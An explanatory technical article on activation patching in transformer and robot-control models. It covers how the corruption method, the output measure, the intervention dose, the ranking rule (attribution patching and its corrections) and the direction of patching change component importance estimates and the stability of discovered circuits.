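# How activation-patching estimates depend on the ranking of channels and the size of the intervention

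## What does activation patching measure, and which choices change the number?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that call for different outputs, copies some of the activations (internal values) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If replacing the output of one small part turns a wrong answer into the right one, that is evidence that the part carries information the answer depends on. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

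Most of the networks in this literature are transformer language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. A series of layers then adds to these vectors in turn. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A component is any part whose output an experimenter can replace during a run, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. The smallest kind of component is a channel, which is a single coordinate of an activation vector.

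A patching experiment usually yields one number per component. That number depends on the component, but also on which two inputs the researchers chose, the direction of copying between them, how many components they changed at once and by how much, and what they measured at the output. Changing some of these choices can make a component appear harmful when it had appeared helpful.

### One experiment, step by step

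The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analysed GPT-2 small on this task. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and they attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of those 144 heads.

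1. The researcher picks two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt differs from it by one word, "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and its right answer is "John".
2. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores the output of every head.
3. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt without interference.
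4. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with its stored clean value. All later layers compute their outputs afresh from the altered state.
5. The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the other heads.

Researchers usually compare the runs by their logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. (The right name's mean probability was only 49%, so much of the rest must go to words that are neither name.) The corrupted prompt above is also an IOI sentence, with the roles exchanged, so "Mary" minus "John" should be about as large there but negative.

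Raw logit differences vary between tasks and models, and most studies therefore rescale them:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0. The patch has closed 3.5 of the gap of 7, so the recovery is 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference.

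The ratio can also fall outside that range. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model in which nine tokens of Latin switch the output from English to French. When they patched single MLPs in layers 5 to 30, recovery was between −5% and −20%. They attribute the negative values to a mismatch between one clean component and its corrupted surroundings, rather than concluding that these MLPs suppress French.

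A sizeable recovery also does not show that the patched place is where the two inputs differ. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) applied the same ratio, unclipped, to two models that read values off bar charts. In each pair of charts, one bar differed in height by a single tick. Restoring the image tokens around the changed top of the bar gave mean recoveries of 0.78 and 0.94 in the two models. Restoring the tokens over the body of the bar, which was identical in both charts, still gave 0.33 and 0.49. This may be because some tokens straddle the boundary or because earlier processing had already spread the information.

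The procedure above is called denoising. The researcher copies clean values into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted values into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour, so patching a helpful component lowers the logit difference. Noising scores are generally not just the denoising scores with the sign reversed.

### Three meanings of "size"

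The size of an intervention can refer to three separate quantities: the number of components patched, the length of the step for each component, or the total change in the activations.

The set size, K, is the number of components the researcher patches at once. Patching one head is K = 1, and patching the ten highest-scoring heads is K = 10.

Dose, t, says how far a value moves towards its value in the other run:

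value used = own value + t × (value in the other run − own value)

At a dose of t = 0, the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it is fully swapped, as in the standard procedure. A dose above 1 moves the activation past the swapped-in value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines a partial swap the same way and uses doses up to t = 4, which is four times the full distance between the two runs.

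Displacement norm is the length of the vector by which the patch changes the activations. For a set of separate channels, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One channel (K = 1) that changes by 5 units has the same displacement norm as 25 channels (K = 25) that change by 1 unit each, so K does not determine the norm. Dose does not determine it either. At t = 1 the patch fully swaps every component, but the size of each change depends on how much the component's values differ between the two prompts.

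### A constructed example with three channels

A made-up case with three channels shows how much can hang on these choices. Suppose that denoising channels A, B and C at doses a, b and c changes the logit difference by

2a + 1.5b + 3c − 3.5c² − 4ab

and that a full swap moves their activations by 1, 2 and 5 units. Channel C helps at first and does harm when it moves too far, because of the squared term. Channels A and B each help alone and get in each other's way, because of the product.

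A researcher who wants to patch only the most important channels can rank them in three obvious ways. Ranking by gradient, the slope of the output measure at zero dose, gives C, A, B, with slopes of 3, 2 and 1.5. Ranking by the effect of patching each channel alone at full dose gives A, B, C, with effects of +2, +1.5 and −0.5. Ranking by how much the activation changes gives C, B, A. The table shows the effect on the logit difference of patching the top K channels from each ranking at full dose.

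| Ranking rule | Order | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at zero dose | C, A, B | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact single patches | A, B, C | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Size of activation change | C, B, A | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Ranking channels by exact single patches selects the best single channel but the worst pair, while ranking by gradient selects the worst single channel but the best pair. Which rule looks better therefore depends on whether the test uses K = 1 or K = 2. At K = 3 the rules agree only because each selects every channel.

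The dose matters just as much. When A and B move together at a shared dose t, the effect is 3.5t − 4t². It peaks at about +0.77 near t = 0.44, falls back to zero at t = 0.875 and reaches −0.5 at the full swap (t = 1). So the pair appears to help at half dose (+0.75) but harm at full dose.

Patching sets of equal size can also move the activations by different distances. Patching A and B moves them by √5, about 2.2 units, whereas patching C and A moves them by √26, about 5.1 units. The second displacement is more than twice as large, so that pair's better score at K = 2 might be partly due to the size of the intervention.

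This shows that patching scores could reverse in this way without any measurement error, but not that they do so in trained networks.

### How much the method matters in real models

Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* as, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of how the details of patching affect its results. They took tasks from earlier work, used only denoising, and varied the corruption method, the output measure and the number of layers patched at once.

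There are two common ways to make a corrupted run. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other swaps the key tokens for similar ones, as when "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". In a well-known 2022 study of factual recall, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise and found that recall was concentrated in the early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but with token swaps the peak was hardly noticeable. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Noise does not always give the larger peak, however. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token swaps gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and on multiplication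 the two methods nearly agreed.

On IOI, they patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table lists some of their results. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Corruption | Output measure | Heads that appear to help | Heads that appear to harm |
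|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Most of the lists overlap, and three helpful heads (5.5, 7.9 and 8.6) appear under every variation. The odd entry is head 0.10, which according to Wang and colleagues helps with the task by detecting that a name has occurred before. It looks harmful when noise is used and the effect is measured by probability. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise not only removes the information under study but also disrupts the components that would use it. Name mover heads, which copy a name into the answer, normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26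 to 0.21. When the researchers restored the heads that steer the name movers, normalised recovery reached 1.04 with the token swap and only 0.49 with noise. They call this evidence tentative, which seems right because it comes from one task in one small model.

A recent check in a larger model gave a similar result. Kulumba and colleagues used noise for their main experiments, but the text produced under noise contained repeated characters, code fragments and the like in 6 of 10 cases. So they repeated the key measurements with a milder corruption, which replaced the Latin trigger tokens with common English words. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points in layers 7, 15 and 31, but in layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

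Part of that gap is arithmetic, because the corrupted run's logit difference appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the recovery formula. Its median was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, against roughly 5.5 in the clean run. If the patched run's logit difference had stayed the same, the lower baseline alone would have raised a recovery of 1% to about 20%. To explain the rest, Kulumba and colleagues propose that noise damages the trigger positions so badly that the heads in layers 4 to 7 cannot assemble the signal even after the patch. Their overall account of the circuit held under both kinds of corruption, although a claim about layer 3 would not have.

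The choice of output measure can also hide a head. In the table, probability misses head 11.10 with token swaps, even though it is one of two heads that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda explain that the right name has an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A harmful component can lower that to zero at most, so its patching effect cannot fall below −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and probability no longer detected either harmful head. The logit difference, which has no floor, still detected both.

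In factual recall, the choice of measure changes which subject tokens seem to matter most. With noise, the summed effects at the last subject token were 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

These findings led Zhang and Nanda to recommend token swaps and the logit difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that the logit difference increases not only when the right answer's logit rises but also when the wrong answer's logit falls. The wrong answer usually has a high logit in a corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions can look like a partial recovery. They advise also looking at the two logits separately.

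The results also depend on which word is corrupted. The experiments in the table changed the second mention of the subject and detected only one of the three name mover heads, 9.9. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the first two names and left the third alone, the logit difference identified all three (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), along with the two harmful heads and no others. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which had been prominent before, were no longer detected. This is because patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can reveal components that deal with the person, but it will miss components that establish that the answer is a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

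The estimate also depends on how many layers are patched together. Sliding-window patching restores several adjacent layers at once and assigns their joint effect to the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The results would match if the layers acted independently. With noise and probability, the settings of the 2022 study, the peak from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from the sums for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak. The joint effect of these layers is larger than the sum of their separate effects, unlike that of channels A and B in the constructed example, which is smaller. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the patched layers, or that the layers jointly perform a step that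 no single layer can. In either case, the score measures the effect of the whole window, and they recommend trying single layers first.

Their experiments stop at models of 6 billion parameters, and they test only denoising.

### What each direction of patching can show

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising and denoising test different things, and neither result implies the other. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour when everything else starts out corrupted, while noising tests whether they are *necessary* to maintain it when everything else is clean.

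They explain the difference with two small circuits, in each of which two components feed a third. In an AND circuit, the third component needs both inputs. Denoising either input alone achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. A noising sweep therefore finds both inputs, and a denoising sweep finds neither. In an OR circuit, one good input is enough, so denoising either input restores the behaviour, while noising either one has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who sweeps in only one direction could therefore miss the inputs to one kind of circuit without any sign of the omission.

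Denoising can miss early components that a model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its stored clean value already reflects the work of everything before it. The model still needs the head to produce that value. Denoising therefore finds what Heimersheim and Nanda call a "cross-section" of the circuit, a set of points through which all the needed information passes. This set may not include the upstream components that produced the information.

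Noising can misstate the size of a component's effect, as well as whether the component belongs to the circuit. Real models have a counterpart to the OR circuit. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which normally contribute little but compensate, usually incompletely, when the regular name movers are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, noising a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would reduce the difference by only about 0.3.

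## How are channels ranked, and how well do the rankings agree?

Patching one component at a time is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But the model also has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each one on a few hundred prompts would take millions of runs. Researchers who study small components therefore usually rank them by a score that takes little compute and patch only the highest-ranked ones.

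Let a be a component's own value, a′ its value in the other run, and δ = a′ − a the change that a full swap makes. M is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and the gradient g is the slope of M with respect to a. For a head or a layer, a, a′, δ and g are vectors, and g · δ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the network, and a backward pass computes the gradients for all components at once.

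| Ranking rule | Score | Cost per pair of prompts | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation change | length of δ | 2 forward passes | Which values differ most between the two inputs? |
| Gradient | length of g | 1 forward, 1 backward | Where would a tiny nudge change the output most? |
| Attribution patching | g · δ | 2 forward, 1 backward | What would a full swap do if the output responded in a straight line? |
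| Path-averaged gradient (EAP-IG) | δ · (average of g at m points between the two inputs) | about m forward and m backward | What share of the total change falls to this component when the whole input changes gradually? |
| Exact single patch | M(a + δ) − M(a) | 1 forward per component, plus the stored runs | What does a full swap of this component do when nothing else is patched? |

The first two rules each use only one measure, either how much a channel differs between the two prompts or how sensitive the output is to that channel. A channel can score high on one and low on the other. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, multiplies the two measures.

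These rules can rank the same channels in opposite orders, as the three-channel example shows. Its slopes of 3, 2 and 1.5 for channels C, A and B were measured per unit of dose, so they already include the activation change and are attribution-patching scores. The gradients per unit of activation are 2 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.6 for C. The raw gradient therefore ranks the channels A, B, C, the reverse of their order by activation change.

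Path averaging has two versions, which measure different effects. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all the activations change together. If A, B and C all move at the same pace, their scores are 0, −0.5 and −0.5. These add up to the joint effect of −1.0, but A's score of 0 doesn't show that patching A alone has an effect of +2. The other version moves one component and holds the rest still. With enough steps it should recover the exact single-patch effect, but it takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task.

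### Why a straight-line estimate can have the wrong size or sign

Attribution patching is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope, its curvature and so on:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. The term ½ δᵀHδ measures how the output curves along the direction the patch moves the activation. Attribution patching keeps only g · δ, so the remaining terms are its error.

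The estimate tends to be too small in magnitude if the curvature term has the same sign as the slope term, and too large if it has the opposite sign. If an opposite-signed curvature term also exceeds the slope term in magnitude, the estimate has the wrong sign, provided the remainder is small. For example, channel C has a slope term of +3 and a curvature term of −3.5, so attribution patching predicts a helpful effect of +3, while the exact effect is −0.5.

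Attention is a common source of such errors. A head converts its attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which flattens out when one position already has nearly all the weight. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first then gets 99.75% of the attention, and the gradient is close to zero because a slight change in its score makes almost no difference. If a patch reverses the gap from +6 to −6, the straight-line estimate is that the first position's weight falls by about 3 percentage points, but it actually falls to 0.25%. A ranking based on that gradient would miss this large change.

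Researchers noticed these problems early. In 2023, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the same formula to edges, the connections between pairs of components. On the task for which they plotted the comparison with exact patching, R² was only 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variance. When they moved the activations gradually between the two runs, the output followed a concave curve. On a concave curve the slope at the start overstates the total change and the slope at the end understates it, so the estimate depends on which run supplies the gradient. (Exact patching can also rank components differently in the two directions, for other reasons.)

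In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues described two kinds of false negative, meaning components that matter but receive a low score. One is saturated attention, as in the example above. The other is cancellation, which can occur when a component affects the output directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the true effects are +1.0 and −0.6 but the estimates are +1.0 and −1.0, the score is zero although the real effect is 0.4. For saturated attention, their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights after a change instead of relying on the slope of softmax. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with different layers blocked, so that opposing effects do not always offset each other.

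### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang estimate the missing curvature term directly. They get Hδ from a Hessian-vector product, which takes one more backward pass and doesn't require the full Hessian. They then add half of δᵀHδ to the attribution score. For channel C this gives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which is exact because the example has no terms above second order. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimate took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

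The same quantity provides a warning sign:

reliability ratio = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A ratio near 0 suggests the straight-line estimate is reliable, while at a ratio near 1 the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. Channel C has a ratio of 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on the five components with the largest exact effects in each task. They measured the average error of the estimated scores as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows some of their results. The five-step version divides the swap into five shorter moves and corrects each one. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

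| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

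On IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, the five-step correction removes more than 80% of the error. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the swap moves the activations too far for a single quadratic curve to fit. On factual recall, all the estimates remain poor.

The remaining errors are probably not due only to taking too few steps. Averaging the gradient along a single component's own path should approach the exact effect as the steps become finer, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Numerical precision or a very abrupt change along the path might explain this, but the reported results are not enough to tell.

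Accuracy also depends on the kind of component. These are the median errors, relative to the exact effect, for Pythia-410M:

| Component | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before their activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after their activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole vector passed between layers (residual stream) | 45.4% | 13.6% |

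The two neuron rows matter most for ranking channels. They differ in whether the neuron is read before or after its activation function, the nonlinear step that turns its summed input into its output. Reading the neuron after this step cuts the median error from 35% to 4%, so researchers should state where they read their channels.

This also fits poorly with Zhang and Wang's main explanation, that most of the error comes from the downstream network and not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. As support, they show that the curvature of the neuron's activation function has almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the full network, and that a correction based on the local curvature alone gives errors above 750%. But their correction, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects M. A local correction that included this factor might do much better. Their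 evidence does show that the curvature of the full network is the safer quantity to use.

They also compared the method with AtP* on Pythia-410M, using their own implementation because no official one exists. For attention heads, AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neurons before the activation function, AtP* only reduced the error from 35.2% to 33.8%, which is unsurprising because it mainly targets attention.

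### Flagging the unreliable scores

A researcher could compute the reliability ratio for every component and correct only the flagged ones. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only these reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%, respectively.

These shares can differ between tests of the same model. In another test on Pythia-410M, which included both heads and neurons, the same threshold flagged 40% of cases. The flagged cases included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. A flag is therefore a reason to run an exact patch, but does not by itself show that the score is wrong. The ratio performed much better when Zhang and Wang excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes or the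 quarter with the smallest effects. Many of the mistakes seem to involve components that would rarely be selected.

The errors affect a ranking only if they change the order. Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. Between attribution patching and exact patching, τ ranged from 0.35 (Pythia-410M on IOI) to 0.72 (Gemma-2-2B on factual recall), which means the two methods agreed on 68% to 86% of pairs, ignoring ties. The second-order correction changed τ by at most 0.015 in the cases reported.

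Rankings can agree much better near the top than τ suggests, because many of the disagreements are among components with effects close to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 8 of the 10 heads with the largest exact effects and 19 of the top 20. With the correction, it found 9 of the top 10 and all of the top 20.

One of the misplaced heads was 4.11. Its exact effect of 0.765 put it seventh, but attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who patched only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised its rank to 12th and its score to 0.404, about half of its exact effect. Its reliability ratio was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it. On the greater-than task, agreement was worse even among the top-ranked heads. Attribution patching recovered 70% of the top five heads and 49% of the top twenty, and the five-step correction raised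 these figures to 83% and 54%.

### The same estimate in two robot models

The reliability of attribution patching can also differ sharply between models with the same general purpose. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots by producing movements from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers altered the instruction, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text altogether. They then patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the part that generates movements, and measured the model's prediction error relative to a recorded demonstration.

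For GR00T N1.7, attribution patching and exact patching had a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were similar, at 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5.

In π0.5, attribution patching failed most clearly on reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, it gave slightly positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave clearly negative ones, about −0.05 to −0.35. A ranking by estimated effect would have treated these layers as nearly irrelevant. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that reversing the directions may trigger a threshold or saturation effect.

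This kind of alteration does not explain the whole mismatch. Without it, the ordinary correlation for π0.5 rises only to 0.097 and the rank correlation to 0.251, which is still not significant at the 5% level. The high correlation for GR00T N1.7 does not show that the estimates are the right size, because correlation ignores scale. It would be just as high if every estimate were half the true effect.

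It is not clear why the two models gave different results. Changing a whole layer's output is a large intervention, and Zhang and Wang also found large errors for whole-layer vectors, but the intervention was equally broad in GR00T N1.7. The models differ in how language reaches the part that generates movements, but also in other ways, so Wulff and Cangelosi treat any link to the architecture as a hypothesis.

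At the opposite extreme, Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small on IOI. These features are directions in activation space learned by a separate network, a sparse autoencoder. The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was at least 0.9996. A single feature usually accounts for only a small part of the activation vector, so patching it makes a small change, over which a linear approximation may be accurate. Checking a sample of exact patches in the model and component type being studied is safer than relying on a correlation from another study.

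### Does the same ranking come back?

A ranking that matches exact patching on one set of prompts can change on another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studies this in circuit discovery, where researchers average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit for a task.

Some of the instability comes from variation across prompts and remains even when effects are computed exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. If the prompts are independent, averaging over 100 of them would reduce these to standard errors of about 5% and 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a dominant edge, but not to decide between two edges with nearly equal scores at the cut-off.

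Méloux and colleagues compare circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits.

Two of the results look especially alarming. Both come from running the discovery method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in seven configurations, changing only the settings and not the data, and comparing each resulting circuit with a median circuit.

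Two circuits for the greater-than task had a Jaccard index of 0.086, sharing 3 of their 35 distinct edges. The median circuit had 28 edges and came from EAP-IG with summed scores and mean patching, which replaces activations with their average value. The other had 10 edges and used median scores and values from a corrupted prompt. Because the circuits differ in size, the highest possible index was 10/28, or 0.36.

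That comparison changed two settings, and a third configuration helps to separate their effects. Keeping the summed scores but switching to corrupted values gave 16 edges and an index of 0.571. With those circuit sizes, all 16 edges must belong to the median circuit. Switching the patching method therefore only shortened the list, and the list changed almost completely when the scores were also aggregated by median.

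The second result is an index of 0.071 on IOI, between the median circuit, which has 6 edges, and a 9-edge circuit found by averaging the gradients of the clean and corrupted runs, with no points in between. The two circuits share 1 of their 14 distinct edges. However, all seven IOI circuits were very small and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Disagreement among circuits that hardly reproduce the behaviour is little evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The greater-than result is more troubling, because both of its circuits disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of inputs. On a third task, subject-verb agreement, the overlaps with the median circuit were much higher, between 0.53 and 1.

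Changing the data had a milder effect on average. The researchers made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement. The mean index between pairs of circuits was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Results ranged from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on greater-than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which reduces the effective sample size.

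A core set of edges may stay the same even when the full list changes. Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, producing 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. A claim about those 7 edges is therefore much better supported than a claim about exactly which edges belong to any one circuit.

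### A different estimator and separate templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of this instability is avoidable. They trace some of it to the way EAP-IG averages gradients:

EAP-IG score = (total change in the activation) × (average gradient over all steps)

CEAP score = sum over the steps of (gradient at that step) × (change in the activation during that step)

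The formulas for CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching) and EAP-IG agree when an activation changes at a steady rate as the input moves from one prompt to the other. Otherwise, EAP-IG gives too much weight to gradients from stretches where the activation hardly changes.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first branch has activation x² and contributes the square of that activation, so its contribution rises by 1. The second has activation x and contributes 0.8 times that activation, so its contribution rises by 0.8. CEAP correctly gives 1 and 0.8, but EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, so it wrongly ranks the second branch first.

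Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their exact patching effects, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. The theorem does not cover interactions, which real networks also contain. In the three-channel example, where all activations change at the same constant rate, CEAP gives the same scores as EAP-IG, including 0 for channel A.

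They also tested resampling with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the circuits found with each set. Across sets, CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, or more, and they reproduced the full models' behaviour about as well. The test varied only the data, so it does not measure the effect of changing settings, which produced the overlaps of 0.086 and 0.071.

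Their second explanation concerns prompt templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with different words. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges with each other, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Averaging the scores over both groups would then produce a mixture that describes neither group and depends on how many prompts came from each.

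This may be compatible with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can be similar even when individual prompts use different edges. They also did not paraphrase prompts for the subject-verb task, where Wu and colleagues show the clearest split. Wu and colleagues report that results for IOI and greater-than also depend on the template, so ranking components separately for each template is a sensible check on all three tasks.

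*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads and MLP weight matrices without a corrupted prompt. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, then scores each component by how much it contributes to the directions these gradients share. It reports results comparable to or better than those of the EAP family on twelve tasks in two small models. Dropping the corrupted prompt removes one arbitrary choice, but without a second run there is no activation change δ, so the scores cannot predict the effect of any particular swap.

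### Is a small set with a large effect surprising?

If a researcher ranks 10,000 channels by activation change times gradient, the top 1% can have a larger predicted effect than the whole network even if the behaviour is not concentrated in those 100 channels.

The same pattern appears in pure noise. If each channel's activation change and gradient are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their products are positive and negative equally often and mostly cancel, so the total over 10,000 channels will usually lie between −200 and +200. But the 100 largest positive products add up to about 390, because selecting from the top of the ranking leaves out the negative products that would have offset them.

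Real channels are not random numbers, and an exact patch of the selected set tests more than this sum does, because it includes curvature and interactions between channels. An exact effect close to the prediction would show that the estimate works for that set, but not that the behaviour is unusually concentrated, since a network with no special structure could produce the same predicted total. Showing concentration requires comparing the result with what the same ranking rule selects when there is no such structure, preferably on prompts not used in the selection.

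## Why does the direction of the patch change a component's rank and sign?

Exact patching avoids the linear-approximation error of attribution patching, but it still gives every component two effects, one for denoising and one for noising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two differ. In the paper's measurements, one attention head ranks 2nd out of 144 by one effect and 142nd by the other.

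### Two effects from four runs

There are four possible runs for any one component, because the component can have its clean or corrupted value, and so can everything around it.

| Run | Component's value | Input to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean |
| Noised | corrupted | clean |
| Denoised | clean | corrupted |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted |

If each run's name stands for its logit difference, then:

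natural indirect effect (noising) = clean − noised

pure indirect effect (denoising) = denoised − corrupted

interaction = natural − pure = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

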